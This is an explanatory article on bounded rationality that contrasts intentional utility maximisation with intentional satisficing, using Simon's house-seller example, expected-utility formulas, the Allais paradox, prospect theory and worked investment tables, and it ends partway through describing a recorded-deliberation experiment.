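# Intentional utility maximisation and intentional satisficing as models of boundedly rational choice

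## The two models and what makes them intentional

Intentional utility maximisation and intentional satisficing are two accounts of how a person reaches a deliberate decision. Both are models of bounded rationality, which is purposeful decision making with limited information, attention and computing power. An intentional maximiser deliberates to find the option with the highest overall value, while an intentional satisficer deliberates to find one that meets her aspiration levels, the lowest results she will accept.

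Take someone selling a house. She has an offer of $15,500 and a week left before she must sell. She expects one more buyer, who will offer $14,000, $16,000 or $18,000, and she thinks these three equally likely. (The sums are small because the example is old: the American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), wrote of a seller who regards $15,000 as acceptable.)

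| | Last buyer offers $14,000 | Last buyer offers $16,000 | Last buyer offers $18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell now | $15,500 | $15,500 | $15,500 |
| Wait | $14,000 | $16,000 | $18,000 |

If she is a maximiser who cares about the expected price, she averages the bottom row, gets $16,000, and waits because this is more than $15,500. If she is a satisficer who needs at least $15,000 to pay off a loan, whatever the last buyer does, then she sells. The $15,500 offer meets that requirement, so she has no reason to work out what waiting would bring. If she had worked it out, she would have rejected waiting because it might bring only $14,000.

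If the offer in hand were $17,000 instead, both sellers would take it, and a neighbour who saw only the sale could not tell which kind of seller had made it. The models differ in how the seller reasons before the sale.

### Options, scenarios and what the agent knows

Each row of the table is an option the agent can choose. Each column is a scenario, often called a "state", which is one way the circumstances beyond her control might turn out. The cells hold the consequences. Werner Güth builds both models from these parts in *Prior-Free Optimality and Satisficing* (2008). *U<sub>i</sub>(c)* is the result of option *c* in scenario *i*. The maximiser gives each scenario a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and picks the option with the largest sum of *p<sub>i</sub>U<sub>i</sub>(c)*. The satisficer gives each scenario an aspiration level *A<sub>i</sub>* and looks for an option with *U<sub>i</sub>(c)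 ≥ A<sub>i</sub>* in every scenario. Her test uses no probabilities, and a high result in one scenario cannot make up for a failure in another.

How much of the table the agent can fill in depends on the decision. In *Satisficing*, a survey of more than sixty years of research, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) distinguish four cases. Under certainty, each option has one possible outcome and the agent knows it. Under risk, she knows all the options, scenarios, consequences and probabilities. Under ambiguity, she knows all of these except the probabilities. Under uncertainty, some scenarios or consequences are missing from the table because nobody could have foreseen them when deciding.

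The house seller faces risk if she knows the odds of the three offers, and ambiguity if she knows only that one of the three will come. She faces uncertainty if something she has not thought of might happen, such as the city announcing a new road past the garden. Economists often use "ambiguity" and "uncertainty" as synonyms, but an agent who lacks probabilities can still guess them for the scenarios she has thought of, which she cannot do for the others. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose axioms underlie much of modern expected utility theory, gave planning a picnic as an example of a decision to which the theory does not properly apply.

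A fully specified problem can also be too large to solve. Artinger and colleagues note that chess has roughly 10<sup>120</sup> possible games, so no person or machine can find the best move by going through them all. They call such problems intractable.

Dropping probabilities helps the satisficer under ambiguity. It helps her less under uncertainty, at least in Güth's version of the model, because she still has to list the scenarios for which she sets aspiration levels. If the new road isn't on her list, her test won't cover it.

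### Simon's case against global rationality

Simon used "global rationality" for the reasoning of the economist's "economic man", who knows the relevant facts of his surroundings, has stable and well-organised preferences, and can calculate which course of action serves them best. According to Simon, such a chooser must specify every possible outcome exactly, which leaves no room for unanticipated consequences, and attach a definite pay-off, or at least a definite range of pay-offs, to each one. He must also be able to consistently rank any pay-off against any other. Unless he plans only for the worst case, he must either know what will follow from each option or attach definite probabilities to the possible outcomes.

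Simon saw "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He relied on introspection and what he called casual empiricism, not on experiments, and he granted that the unconscious might be a better decision-maker than the conscious mind. So his 1955 argument shifts the burden of proof but does not refute the claim that people perform these computations.

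Simon had made field observations in 1934–35, when he studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran jointly. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that the heads of the two agencies appeared to agree on the programme's aims but constantly quarrelled over how to divide the money between physical maintenance and play supervision. One man thought of a playground as a green oasis in a grey city, the other as a place where children play together under adult guidance. According to Simon's economics books, they should have balanced the marginal return of one activity against that of the other, but nobody had any measure of what an extra dollar of either produced. This is a single case, but a telling one, because better arithmetic would not have helped either man without those figures.

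One of the two parts of Simon's replacement is the aspiration level. Instead of using a finely graded pay-off scale, the chooser rates outcomes as either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the aspiration level is the border between the two. Simon anticipated the objection that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, even if both prices are satisfactory. He replied that sellers often get their offers one at a time and must answer each before the next arrives, so they may never have to choose between the two prices. He added that a two-valued scale can be a fair approximation to the full one where extra money brings sharply diminishing benefit. Aspiration levels also work where a choice serves several goals with no common measure. Someone comparing jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness of the work and prestige can set a level for each without deciding how much salary a mild winter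 is worth.

The other part is search. Economic man has all his options in front of him, whereas Simon's chooser has to find them, examines them in some order, and takes the first satisfactory one. The level that counts as satisfactory tends to fall when such options are hard to find and rise when they are easy to find. Simon tried to estimate how much this reduces the analysis, using two chess positions. A sequence of eight moves by each player allows about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he cut the analysis to fewer than 100 variations in each. Two positions that he worked through himself are weak evidence about chess players in general, but a reduction of that size hardly depends on the details.

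In the 1955 paper, Simon wrote only of "satisfactory" pay-offs and alternatives. He introduced the word "satisfice", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in a companion paper in 1956. The term "bounded rationality" followed in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*. Simon took the idea of an aspiration level from psychology, where Kurt Lewin, Tamara Dembo and others had studied it since around 1930.

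### What "intentional" means

A choice is intentional, in the sense used here, when the agent's goal guides the deliberation that leads to it. The maximising seller compares options by one overall value she has in mind, and would change her plan if she believed another option scored higher. The satisficing seller has one or more aspiration levels in mind and checks options against them. She stops because an option meets them, and learning that a better one exists gives her no reason to reconsider.

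Intentional models differ from as-if explanations, which claim that choices look as though a rule had produced them but not that the agent follows the rule. Güth and Kliemt (2004) insist on this difference in *Perfect or Bounded Rationality?* and think that "conscious and intentional maximization" does not lie at the root of human choice. Even if all behaviour did fit a maximising rule, they argue, that would be an astonishing fact that the rule would not explain. Intentional maximisation can still be a serious hypothesis about some people some of the time, but it then has to be tested against evidence about how people deliberate as well as what they choose. Simon pointed out that researchers can gather such evidence with "microscopes" for decisions, techniques that can follow a person's behaviour second by second. Güth (2010) describes experiments that ask participants for their aspirations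 directly instead of using the usual method of inferring goals from choices.

An agent can intend to maximise and still miss the maximum. A seller who does so because she misjudges the odds, waits, and ends up with $14,000 is still a maximiser. A satisficer, in turn, may choose the best option by chance. Neither model requires the agent to know any theory. A seller who tells her brother that she won't take less than $15,000 has an aspiration level, even if she doesn't know the term.

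In both models, the agent chooses before she learns which scenario will occur, so, as Güth observes, she has to anticipate what each choice would bring in every scenario. Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016), in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, call such reasoning consequentialist, meaning that the agent relies on beliefs about how her choice, together with chance events and other factors outside her control, causes the results she cares about.

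This excludes much ordinary behaviour. A man who accepts the third offer because his father always did is following a habit. If he asks whatever price his neighbour asked, he is imitating. If he repeats what worked last time and drops what failed, he is learning by trial and error. Any of these can produce excellent results without any thought about consequences. Güth and Kliemt quote the economist Joseph Schumpeter on the peasant who sells his calf as cunningly as a stockbroker sells shares. Schumpeter attributed this to countless precedents that, over generations, had shaped the peasant's conduct and weeded out what did not work, which would mean that the good price owes little to any calculation by the peasant.

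Real people move between these modes. Güth suggests in *Methodological Dualism* that someone who knows nothing about a situation may start with trial and error and turn to weighing consequences once better informed. People also draw on past experience when they deliberate. A seller may base her odds, or her $15,000, on last year's sales in the same street, and she is still deliberating as long as she uses these figures to judge what her options will bring.

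### Maximising within limits

In Simon's account, a boundedly rational agent can maximise as well as satisfice. In his Nobel lecture he described two ways of coping with a problem too hard to solve in full. The agent can simplify the problem until the best solution is computable, or keep more of the real problem and settle for a solution that is good enough. He held that neither approach is better in general, and that management science used both.

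Simon had worked on an example of the simplifying kind with Charles Holt, Franco Modigliani and John Muth. A company faces fluctuating demand and can smooth its production and employment by holding stock, which costs money. The best policy is generally very hard to compute. Simon and his colleagues assumed that all the relevant costs were quadratic, meaning that each rises with the square of a quantity. A simple linear formula then gives the best decision, and the company needs to know only the expected level of future sales, not the rest of their distribution. The formula is optimal if costs are exactly quadratic, but at best satisfactory for a real company, whose costs are only roughly quadratic.

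The maximising house seller did much the same when she reduced the whole market to one more buyer and three round numbers. She is a maximiser because she looks for the best option within that simplified picture. Simon was willing to call this satisficing too, since the result is only good enough for the real world. That usage blurs the comparison because it describes the quality of the result, whereas the terms "intentional maximiser" and "intentional satisficer" describe the aim of the deliberation.

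Even in her simplified model of the decision, the maximiser needs a probability for each scenario and a single scale of value for all the consequences. The Milwaukee officials could not have met these requirements even with a very short list of options.

### Who developed each side

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that rational agents should maximise expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatised the idea in 1944, and Savage extended it in 1954 to probabilities that express a person's own degrees of belief. These results are about consistent preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey certain axioms ranks the gambles exactly as an expected-utility calculation would, even if she never calculates anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their work and Paul Samuelson's on revealed preference turned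 economists' attention from how people reason to what they choose. The model of intentional maximisation therefore interprets the theory as a description of how people reason, which its founders did not need to do.

Simon's 1955 paper on satisficing was cited only 35 times up to 1969, according to Artinger and colleagues. In Germany in 1962, Heinz Sauermann and Reinhard Selten published a theory of how firms adapt their aspirations. Selten, who won a Nobel prize for work on fully rational players in games, told an audience at the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings that bounded rationality rests on search, satisficing and adapting aspirations. The economist Güth and the philosopher Kliemt developed the forward-looking version of satisficing, which sets an aspiration level for each scenario. Güth has tested it in the laboratory with several co-authors.

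The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues instead study the simple rules that people and organisations actually use and ask in which environments those rules do well. Taking this approach, Artinger and colleagues conclude that satisficing typically does worse than optimising under risk, where the best option can be calculated, but can outperform more complex strategies under uncertainty or when the problem is intractable.

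## Maximising: combining expected consequences into one value

The maximising house seller compared her options by their expected price. More generally, once a maximiser has listed her options and given each scenario a probability, she decides how much each possible consequence is worth to her. She multiplies each of these values by the probability of its scenario, adds up the products for each option, and takes the option with the highest total. Economists call this total the option's expected utility:

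*EU(c) = p<sub>1</sub>u(x<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>u(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + p<sub>n</sub>u(x<sub>n</sub>)*

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the consequence of option *c* in scenario *i*, *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of that scenario, and *u* is the agent's utility function, which measures how much she values each consequence.

### An investor with two assets

This example follows Güth's set-up but uses numbers instead of letters. An investor has 100 to invest for a year. A safe bond repays 1.05 per unit invested. A risky asset repays 1.40 per unit in a boom and 0.70 in a slump. If she puts *c* into the risky asset and the rest into the bond, she ends the year with 105 + 0.35*c* in a boom and 105 − 0.35*c* in a slump.

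If she cared only about the expected amount of money, she would put all 100 into the risky asset as soon as she thought a boom more likely than a slump. A more cautious investor might have the logarithmic utility function *u(x) = ln x*, which Bernoulli used. With this function a 10% gain is worth the same to her at any level of wealth, so an extra unit of money matters less the more she has. If the boom has probability *p*, she wants the *c* that maximises

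*p* ln(105 + 0.35*c*) + (1 − *p*) ln(105 − 0.35*c*).

At the best *c*, investing slightly more would add as much expected utility in the boom as it would take away in the slump:

0.35*p* / (105 + 0.35*c*) = 0.35(1 − *p*) / (105 − 0.35*c*).

Multiplying out gives 0.35*c* = 105(2*p* − 1), or *c* = 300(2*p* − 1). She invests 30 in the risky asset if the probability of a boom is 0.55, and 60 if it is 0.60. She buys only the bond if the probability is 0.50 or below, and only the risky asset if it is two-thirds or above.

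The table compares four options when the boom has probability 0.55. The last column gives the certain amount she would like exactly as much as the investment.

| Risky investment | Wealth in boom | Wealth in slump | Expected wealth | Equally good certain amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.00 | 105.00 | 105.00 | 105.00 |
| 30 | 115.50 | 94.50 | 106.05 | 105.53 |
| 60 | 126.00 | 84.00 | 107.10 | 104.99 |
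| 100 | 140.00 | 70.00 | 108.50 | 102.49 |

She can also arrive at 30 without calculus, by trying 0, 10, 20 and so on and comparing the totals. But she needs a good estimate of the probability. If the true figure is 0.55 and she believes it is 0.60, she will invest 60, which by her own standard is slightly worse than leaving everything in the bond.

### Where the inputs come from

The investor lists only two scenarios, and neither applies if the bond's issuer defaults. Her decision then falls outside expected utility theory, like Savage's picnic. Artinger and colleagues point out that Savage also excluded intractable problems. Many business problems, including scheduling and capital budgeting, are intractable. A firm that can accept or reject each of thirty projects has more than a billion combinations to choose from, and if the projects affect one another, it can't judge them one at a time.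 A maximiser can work out how much further calculation is worthwhile, but that is a new optimisation problem, which later sections discuss under optimal search.

She also needs probabilities, and an observer can't easily infer them from her choices. Borch (1965) gives an example in his lecture notes, *The Economics of Uncertainty VI*. Someone would rather have $10 if a coin lands heads than $100 if the university football team wins its next game. Borch says she may think the team has very little chance, or she may value $100 only a little more than $10. To tell which is true, a researcher has to learn about her beliefs or her values in some other way.

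Values are easier to measure when the probabilities are obvious. Borch describes an experiment in which Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel had students bet small sums at even odds. They set the utility of losing 4 cents at −1 and the utility of winning 6 cents at 1. These two starting values are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Then they looked for a prize *d* such that the student liked a sure 6 cents as much as an even chance of winning *d* or losing 4 cents. For a maximiser, 1 must equal the average of *u(d)* and −1, so *u(d)* is 3. By repeating this with other prizes, they could plot a student's utility function point by point. Four of the 19 students made choices that no utility function could represent.

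### Why multiply and add?

The argument for combining probabilities and values in a weighted sum, rather than in some other way, rests on the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern placed on preferences. *Attitudes Towards Success and Failure* (Alaoui and Penta, 2022) sets out these conditions in their modern form. The agent can compare any two gambles, and her rankings never run in a circle. If she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third (the independence condition). If she ranks three gambles as good, middling and bad, some mixture of the good and the bad one is better than the middling one and some other mixture is worse (the continuity condition), so no result is so terrible that she would refuse every gamble with a tiny chance of it.

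Independence is the condition that people most famously violate. The French economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between A and B, and then between C and D:

| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 100% | – |
| B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| C | – | 11% | 89% |
| D | 10% | – | 90% |

Most people seem to prefer A to B and D to C. For a maximiser, the first choice means 0.11*u*($1 million) is greater than 0.10*u*($5 million) + 0.01*u*(0). The second means 0.11*u*($1 million) is smaller, so no utility function can satisfy both.

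Savage himself chose A and D. When he learned of the contradiction, he switched from D to C and, Borch reports, felt that he had corrected an error. An intentional maximiser should react this way, because she has found that one of her choices did not serve her aim. Someone who understands the contradiction and still wants both A and D has a different aim. Borch doubted that such examples reveal much about economic behaviour, because hardly anyone has practice gambling for millions. He also noted that a person who takes the certain million will probably invest most of it, exchanging A for something like B.

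### Several goals

A maximiser with several goals has to put them on one scale as well. The simplest method is a weighted sum:

*V(c) = w<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub>(c) + w<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub>(c) + … + w<sub>m</sub>v<sub>m</sub>(c)*

Here *v<sub>j</sub>(c)* is how well the option does on goal *j*, and *w<sub>j</sub>* is the weight of that goal. Suppose one job scores 80 out of 100 for salary and 30 for climate, while another scores 50 and 80. The first job has the higher total, 65 to 59, if salary has a weight of 0.7 and climate 0.3, but the second is ahead by 65 to 55 if the weights are equal. The ranking changes when the weight on salary is 0.625, so a job-seeker who has only a vague sense that salary matters more can't tell which job is better.

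The weights set the exchange rate between points on the two scales, so if she redefines what counts as 100 for salary, she has to change the weights too. Adding the scores also assumes that a better climate is worth the same to her at every salary, which may be false if a higher salary would let her fly south each winter. If the outcome also depends on which scenario occurs, she can work out *V* for each scenario and average the results, weighted by probability.

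### A threshold inside the value function

People often care about reaching a particular level, such as the sum they need to repay a loan. A maximiser's utility function can include such a level, so having one does not by itself make someone a satisficer.

If every satisfactory result on Simon's two-valued scale has a utility of 1 and every unsatisfactory result a utility of 0, the expected utility of an option is the probability that its result will be satisfactory. Abbas and Matheson, in *Utility–Probability Duality*, call this an aspiration utility function, and observe that executives who set their managers performance targets are in effect asking them to act on one. A manager who picks the project most likely to meet the target is still maximising, because she weights the scenarios by their probabilities and wants the highest total.

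An agent who maximises her chance of success can choose differently from an intentional satisficer. Suppose both have an aspiration level of 100 and can take either a certain 95 or an even chance of 100 or nothing. The maximiser takes the gamble because it is the only option that can reach 100. The satisficer, who wants 100 in every scenario, can accept neither option. She has to look for another or lower her level, and if she lowers it to 95 in both scenarios, she takes the certain 95.

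If the investor's utility function were only a step, she would be strangely indifferent between investments. Suppose she wants 110 and the boom has probability 0.55. She has to put at least 14.3 into the risky asset to have any chance of reaching 110. All investments from 14.3 to 100 are equally good to her, because each succeeds in a boom and fails in a slump, even though failure could leave her with almost 100 or with 70, depending on how much she invested.

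In *The Utility Concept Applied to the Theory of Insurance*, Borch argued that if a company follows well-defined objectives when it buys reinsurance, a utility function can represent them. For example, a company may want to minimise its probability of ruin. If survival has a utility of 1 and ruin a utility of 0, minimising the probability of ruin is the same as maximising expected utility.

A fixed limit on the probability of ruin is different. Suppose an investor considers only portfolios whose chance of ruin is at most some fixed figure, and picks the one with the highest expected wealth. No increase in expected wealth, however large, will persuade her to go slightly over the limit. This violates the continuity and independence conditions, as Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, explains, so no utility function can represent her preferences. Arzac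 gives an example with two risky assets, in which different limits lead to three different portfolios:

| Share in the first asset | Probability of ruin | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Two-thirds | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| All | 0.75 | 1.12 |

With a limit of 0.60, the investor picks the middle portfolio. But tossing a coin between the other two would also give a probability of ruin of 0.55, with an expected wealth of about 1.01. A maximiser who subtracts a penalty for ruin from her wealth would therefore prefer at least one of those two to the middle portfolio, whatever the size of the penalty. Arzac shows that an investor who cares only about expected wealth and the chance of ruin, and who accepts the conditions of expected utility theory, must have a utility function of this kind, which rises in a straight line with wealth and jumps at the survival level.

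Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration level, probability of success and failure, and expected utility*, generalise the idea. In their model, which Zeisberger (2022), in *Do people care about loss probabilities?*, sets out, the value of a gamble is

*V = p<sub>1</sub>v(x<sub>1</sub>) + … + p<sub>n</sub>v(x<sub>n</sub>) + a · P(success) − b · P(failure)*

where success means a result above the aspiration level, and *a* and *b* measure how much the agent cares about success and failure as such. The formula looks like expected utility with two extra terms, but it is ordinary expected utility. Adding *a* to the value of each successful result and subtracting *b* from the value of each failure gives the same total. The only unusual feature is a jump in the utility function at the aspiration level. Alaoui and Penta confirm that the standard conditions allow such a jump. The continuity condition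 is about mixing probabilities, and it does not require that a small change in money make only a small difference to utility.

Suppose the investor has such a threshold at 100. Her utility is logarithmic, but she loses an extra 0.01 of utility, roughly equivalent to losing 1% of her wealth, whenever she ends up with less than 100. If she invests 14.3 in the risky asset, she has 100 even in a slump. The table gives her gain in expected utility over buying only the bond.

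| Probability of boom | Invest 14.3 and never fall below 100 | Best investment that risks falling below 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.0036 | Invest 30: 0.0050 − 0.0045 = 0.0005 |
| 0.60 | 0.0084 | Invest 60: 0.0201 − 0.0040 = 0.0161 |

When the probability of a boom is 0.55, the maximising investor invests 14.3, and her choice looks like that of someone who insists on keeping her 100. At 0.60 she invests 60 and accepts that a slump would leave her with 84, because the boom is now likely enough to make up for the risk of falling below 100. A satisficing investor who required at least 100 in a slump would keep to that requirement at either probability.

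Expected utility can also be described in terms of targets. Abbas and Matheson cite work by Erio Castagnoli, Robert Bordley and Marco LiCalzi, who read it as the probability of beating an uncertain target. If an agent's utilities run from 0 to 1 and she gives a certain salary a utility of 0.8, this can mean that the salary has an 80% chance of meeting a target she hasn't yet pinned down. So to identify maximisers, we have to check whether people let a better chance in one scenario make up for a failure in another, because maximisers may talk about targets too.

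Li, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Quantifying Bounded Rationality*, present a computer-checked formalisation of satisficing that also uses step functions. For an exact step, their value of an option is again the probability of exceeding the threshold, which makes the agent a maximiser. For utility functions that are only close to a step, they define the value as this probability plus a premium that grows with the range of possible outcomes. In their example of a shopper who judges quality on a scale from 0 to 10, the premium alone is 1, but the shopper's utilities go no higher than 0.95. An expected utility is an average of utilities and can't exceed the highest of them, so this value is not an expected utility. The proofs concern a quantity that the authors stipulate, so they don't show that satisficing is a form of expected utility maximisation.

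### Prospect theory and the evidence for thresholds

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, changes the values and probabilities that go into the expected-utility sum. The agent values gains and losses from a reference point instead of total wealth, and losses count for more than gains of the same size. The agent also replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is higher than the probability when the probability is small and lower when it is large. The agent still multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results, so Di Cagno and colleagues group prospect theory with expected utility as a theory that aggregates across scenarios.

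*An aspirational perspective on the negative risk-return relationship* (Bakó and Neszveda, 2024) illustrates the trade-off using prospect theory's curved value function, without its extra weight on losses or its distortion of probabilities. A 90% chance of winning 2 and a 10% chance of losing 10 then have a combined value of 0.90. Raising the gain to 3 and the loss to 19 increases the value to 1.03, because the extra unit gained in the likely scenario outweighs the nine extra units lost in the unlikely one.

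A reference point also differs from a target that the agent cares only about reaching. Suppose the reference point is 100 and the agent must choose between a certain 95 and an even chance of 100 or nothing. With the typical figures that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992, the certain 95 has a value of about −9 and the gamble about −59. The prospect-theory agent takes the 95, because a small loss is much better than a large one. An agent that maximises its chance of reaching 100 takes the gamble, because it counts any shortfall as failure.

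Zeisberger tested whether people care about the chance of a loss as such. In one experiment, 141 students chose between two lotteries, each with four equally likely results:

| | Results | Probability of loss | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery LOW | −45, +0.50, +1, +52 | 25% | 2.13 |
| Lottery HIGH | −40, −1, −0.50, +56 | 75% | 3.63 |

HIGH has the higher expected value and the slightly lower variance, and prospect theory with its usual parameter values also favours it. Yet in choices of this kind, participants tended to prefer the lottery with fewer losing results. Zeisberger found the same pattern when participants decided how much to invest, and when they learned the probabilities from experience. He concludes that the value function has a jump at zero. In *The safety first expected utility model*, Levy and Levy (2009) also found that people try to avoid results below a critical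 level. This alone could not explain individual choices, so they propose a weighted average of this "safety first" rule and ordinary expected utility.

In *No aspiration to win?*, Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven ran two experiments designed to detect the jump and found no support for an aspiration level at zero. According to Zeisberger, their participants stated the certain amount they considered as good as a lottery, whereas many of the other studies had people choose between two lotteries. This difference in method may explain the conflict. Another possibility is that participants have aspiration levels other than zero. A participant who hopes to go home with 20 may show no jump at zero but a large one at 20, and an experimenter who never asks about her aspirations would miss it.

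Even a clear jump would not show that people satisfice. Both of Zeisberger's lotteries can lose money, so a satisficer who refuses any chance of loss would reject both. His participants had to choose one, and we would expect a maximiser who dislikes losing and considers the probability of a loss to prefer LOW.

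## Satisficing: testing consequences against aspiration levels

Like a maximiser, an intentional satisficer works out what an option would bring in each scenario, but she never adds the results together.

Güth describes a satisficer's deliberation as a series of steps. She first asks which scenarios, or circumstances beyond her control, she does not dare to neglect, and sets an aspiration level for each. Then she tries out an option mentally and checks its result in each scenario in turn. If every result reaches its level, she accepts the option. If one falls short, she tries another option, or revises a level or her list of scenarios.

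### Aspiration profiles

Suppose the agent takes *n* scenarios seriously. Her aspiration profile is the list *A = (A<sub>1</sub>, …, A<sub>n</sub>)*, with one level for each scenario. Güth uses such profiles to define two further terms:

- A profile is satisfiable if there is at least one option *c* with *U<sub>i</sub>(c) ≥ A<sub>i</sub>* in every scenario *i*.
- An agent with a satisfiable profile is satisficing if she chooses an option of this kind.

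A single option has to reach all the levels. If one option is good enough in a boom and another in a slump, the profile may still not be satisfiable.

Whether a profile is satisfiable depends on the options that exist, including those the agent hasn't thought of. She may therefore search for a long time, find nothing, and wrongly conclude that she wants too much. With many scenarios, it can also be very hard to calculate in advance whether any option satisfies the profile. In Güth's account, she starts with a preliminary profile and finds out by trying, without having to make this calculation.

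### The satisficing investor

Take the investor with 100 to divide between a bond and a risky asset. If she puts *c* into the risky asset, she ends the year with 105 − 0.35*c* in a slump and 105 + 0.35*c* in a boom. Suppose she wants at least 91 in a slump and at least 112 in a boom. These are total repayments, so she is prepared to lose 9 of her 100 if things go badly. Her two conditions are

105 − 0.35*c* ≥ 91, which means *c* ≤ 40, and

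105 + 0.35*c* ≥ 112, which means *c* ≥ 20.

Any risky investment from 20 to 40 is acceptable. She can find one without solving the inequalities:

| Risky investment | Wealth in slump (at least 91) | Wealth in boom (at least 112) | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.00 | 105.00 | Too little in a boom |
| 50 | 87.50 | 122.50 | Too little in a slump |
| 25 | 96.25 | 113.75 | Acceptable |

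She stops at 25, which gives her 5.25 more than she required in a slump and 1.75 more in a boom. If she had tried 35 first, she would have stopped there. So we can predict only a range of investments from her aspirations alone, and we would have to know how she searches to predict the exact figure.

For any amount *e*, bond repayment *r*, and risky repayments *l* in a slump and *h* in a boom, the acceptable investments are those with

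(*er* − *A*<sub>1</sub>) / (*r* − *l*) ≥ *c* ≥ (*A*<sub>2</sub> − *er*) / (*h* − *r*),

where *A*<sub>1</sub> is the level for the slump and *A*<sub>2</sub> the level for the boom. (Güth writes the conditions in net gains, after subtracting the amount invested, but the limits he derives are correct only for total repayments.) The table applies the formula to four profiles.

| Level for slump | Level for boom | Acceptable risky investments |
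|---|---|---|
| 70 | 105 | Anything from 0 to 100 |
| 91 | 112 | 20 to 40 |
| 94.5 | 115.5 | Only 30 |
| 98 | 119 | None |

The investor needs to put at most 20 into the risky asset to reach her level of 98 in a slump, but at least 40 to reach her level of 119 in a boom. If she tries 30, she gets 94.5 in a slump and 115.5 in a boom, which are both too low. Investing more would reduce the slump payoff and investing less would reduce the boom payoff, so she can tell from this one trial that no amount will meet both levels. She has to lower one of them or find another asset.

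Stirling, Goodrich and Packard object that aspiration levels of this kind are arbitrary. If the agent sets them too low, she may needlessly give up performance, and if she sets them too high, there may be no solution. They add that a good and attainable level is hard to choose without first exploring what is possible. The first and last rows of the table support their objection. An investor who asks for 70 and 105 will accept whatever she happens to try first, and no choice she makes could count against the claim that she is satisficing. The objection is weaker where trials are easy to run, because the investor can then learn what is possible by testing a few investments and adjusting her levels.

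With aspiration levels of 94.5 and 115.5, the satisficer invests 30, the same amount as the maximiser with logarithmic utility when the probability of a boom is 0.55. If the probability rises to 0.60, that maximiser doubles her risky investment, while the satisficer still invests 30 unless she changes her aspiration levels.

The investor takes a risk because she sets a higher aspiration level for a boom than for a slump. Simon thought it most plausible that an agent facing several possible consequences would set the same level for all of them, as a minimum guaranteed pay-off. An investor who did this would never need the risky asset, because the bond alone meets any common level up to 105 and no investment meets a higher one in a slump. For investment decisions, then, Güth's separate levels improve on Simon's single one. They also distinguish the satisficer from an extreme pessimist, who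 picks the option with the best worst result. The pessimist buys only the bond, which the investor rejects because she wants 112 in a boom.

### Scenarios and probabilities

Güth compares the satisficer to a group of "multiple selves". The investor consults "Dooma", who will live through the slump, and "Booma", who will enjoy the boom. Each states what she needs, and the investment has to satisfy both. Güth thinks people often lack probabilities for weighing one self against the other, and may be as reluctant to do so as to weigh one person's gain against another's loss.

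The same problem arises in welfare economics when someone must choose for a whole society without knowing what her own position in it will be. The economist John Harsanyi gave every position equal weight, while the philosopher John Rawls gave all the weight to the worst position. A satisficer would set a minimum for each position. The analogy is imperfect because when a policy makes one person rich and another poor, the rich person's gain does nothing for the poor one, whereas an investor who loses money in a slump accepted that risk herself for the sake of a boom. The investor therefore has less reason to refuse the trade-off, though she may still not know how to make it.

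A satisficer who knows the probabilities can use them when she sets her levels. Di Cagno and colleagues suggest that she may set a higher level for the likelier scenario and a lower one for the other. If our investor expects a boom, she might ask for 115.5 in a boom and 91 in a slump, and would invest between 30 and 40. If she expects a slump, she might ask for 108.5 and 98, and would invest between 10 and 20. Once she has set her levels, she tests each investment in the same way whether the probability of a boom is 0.55 or 0.95.

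This makes the model more realistic but harder to test, since both kinds of investor now take more risk when a boom becomes more likely. We can calculate how much more risk the maximiser will take, but Di Cagno and colleagues predict only that people will react "mainly qualitatively" to the probabilities, which would fit a shift of almost any size.

An agent may even weigh the scenarios against each other while she sets her levels. *A satisficing approach to eliciting risk preferences* uses an experimental method that encourages this. Participants choose the worst portfolio outcome they would accept, knowing that accepting a worse one improves the best outcome. For our investor, every unit she gives up in a slump allows her to ask for one more in a boom. The paper links people's answers to the portfolios they would choose under expected utility theory. Someone who sets her levels this way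 has already traded off results across scenarios, although the test itself requires no such comparison.

Her choice of scenarios matters as much as her levels. Suppose the investor adds a third scenario, in which the bond's issuer defaults, the bond repays nothing, and the risky asset repays 0.70. If she wants at least 21 left, she must put at least 30 into the risky asset, so the acceptable range narrows from 20–40 to 30–40. If she wants at least 35 left, she must put in at least 50, which is more than her level for the slump allows, so no investment is acceptable, even if she thinks a default extremely unlikely. Such a remote scenario would usually change a maximiser's totals only slightly. A satisficer who finds the result unacceptable has to lower her level for the default or ignore the scenario, and in practice many people probably ignore it.

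There is some direct evidence that people look at separate outcomes without averaging them. Berninghaus, Güth and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing Mental Models via Recording the Decision Deliberations of Pairs*, recorded 16 pairs of participants while they discussed an investment. A pair could refuse to invest and get 15 points. If they invested, they had an even chance of 24 points. If they didn't get the 24 points, they could stop with 12 or continue, with an even chance of 18 or 2. Each point raised their chance of winning €15 instead of €5 by one in thirty. Investing and then stopping was best, with an average of 18 points, compared with 17 for investing and continuing and 15 for not investing.

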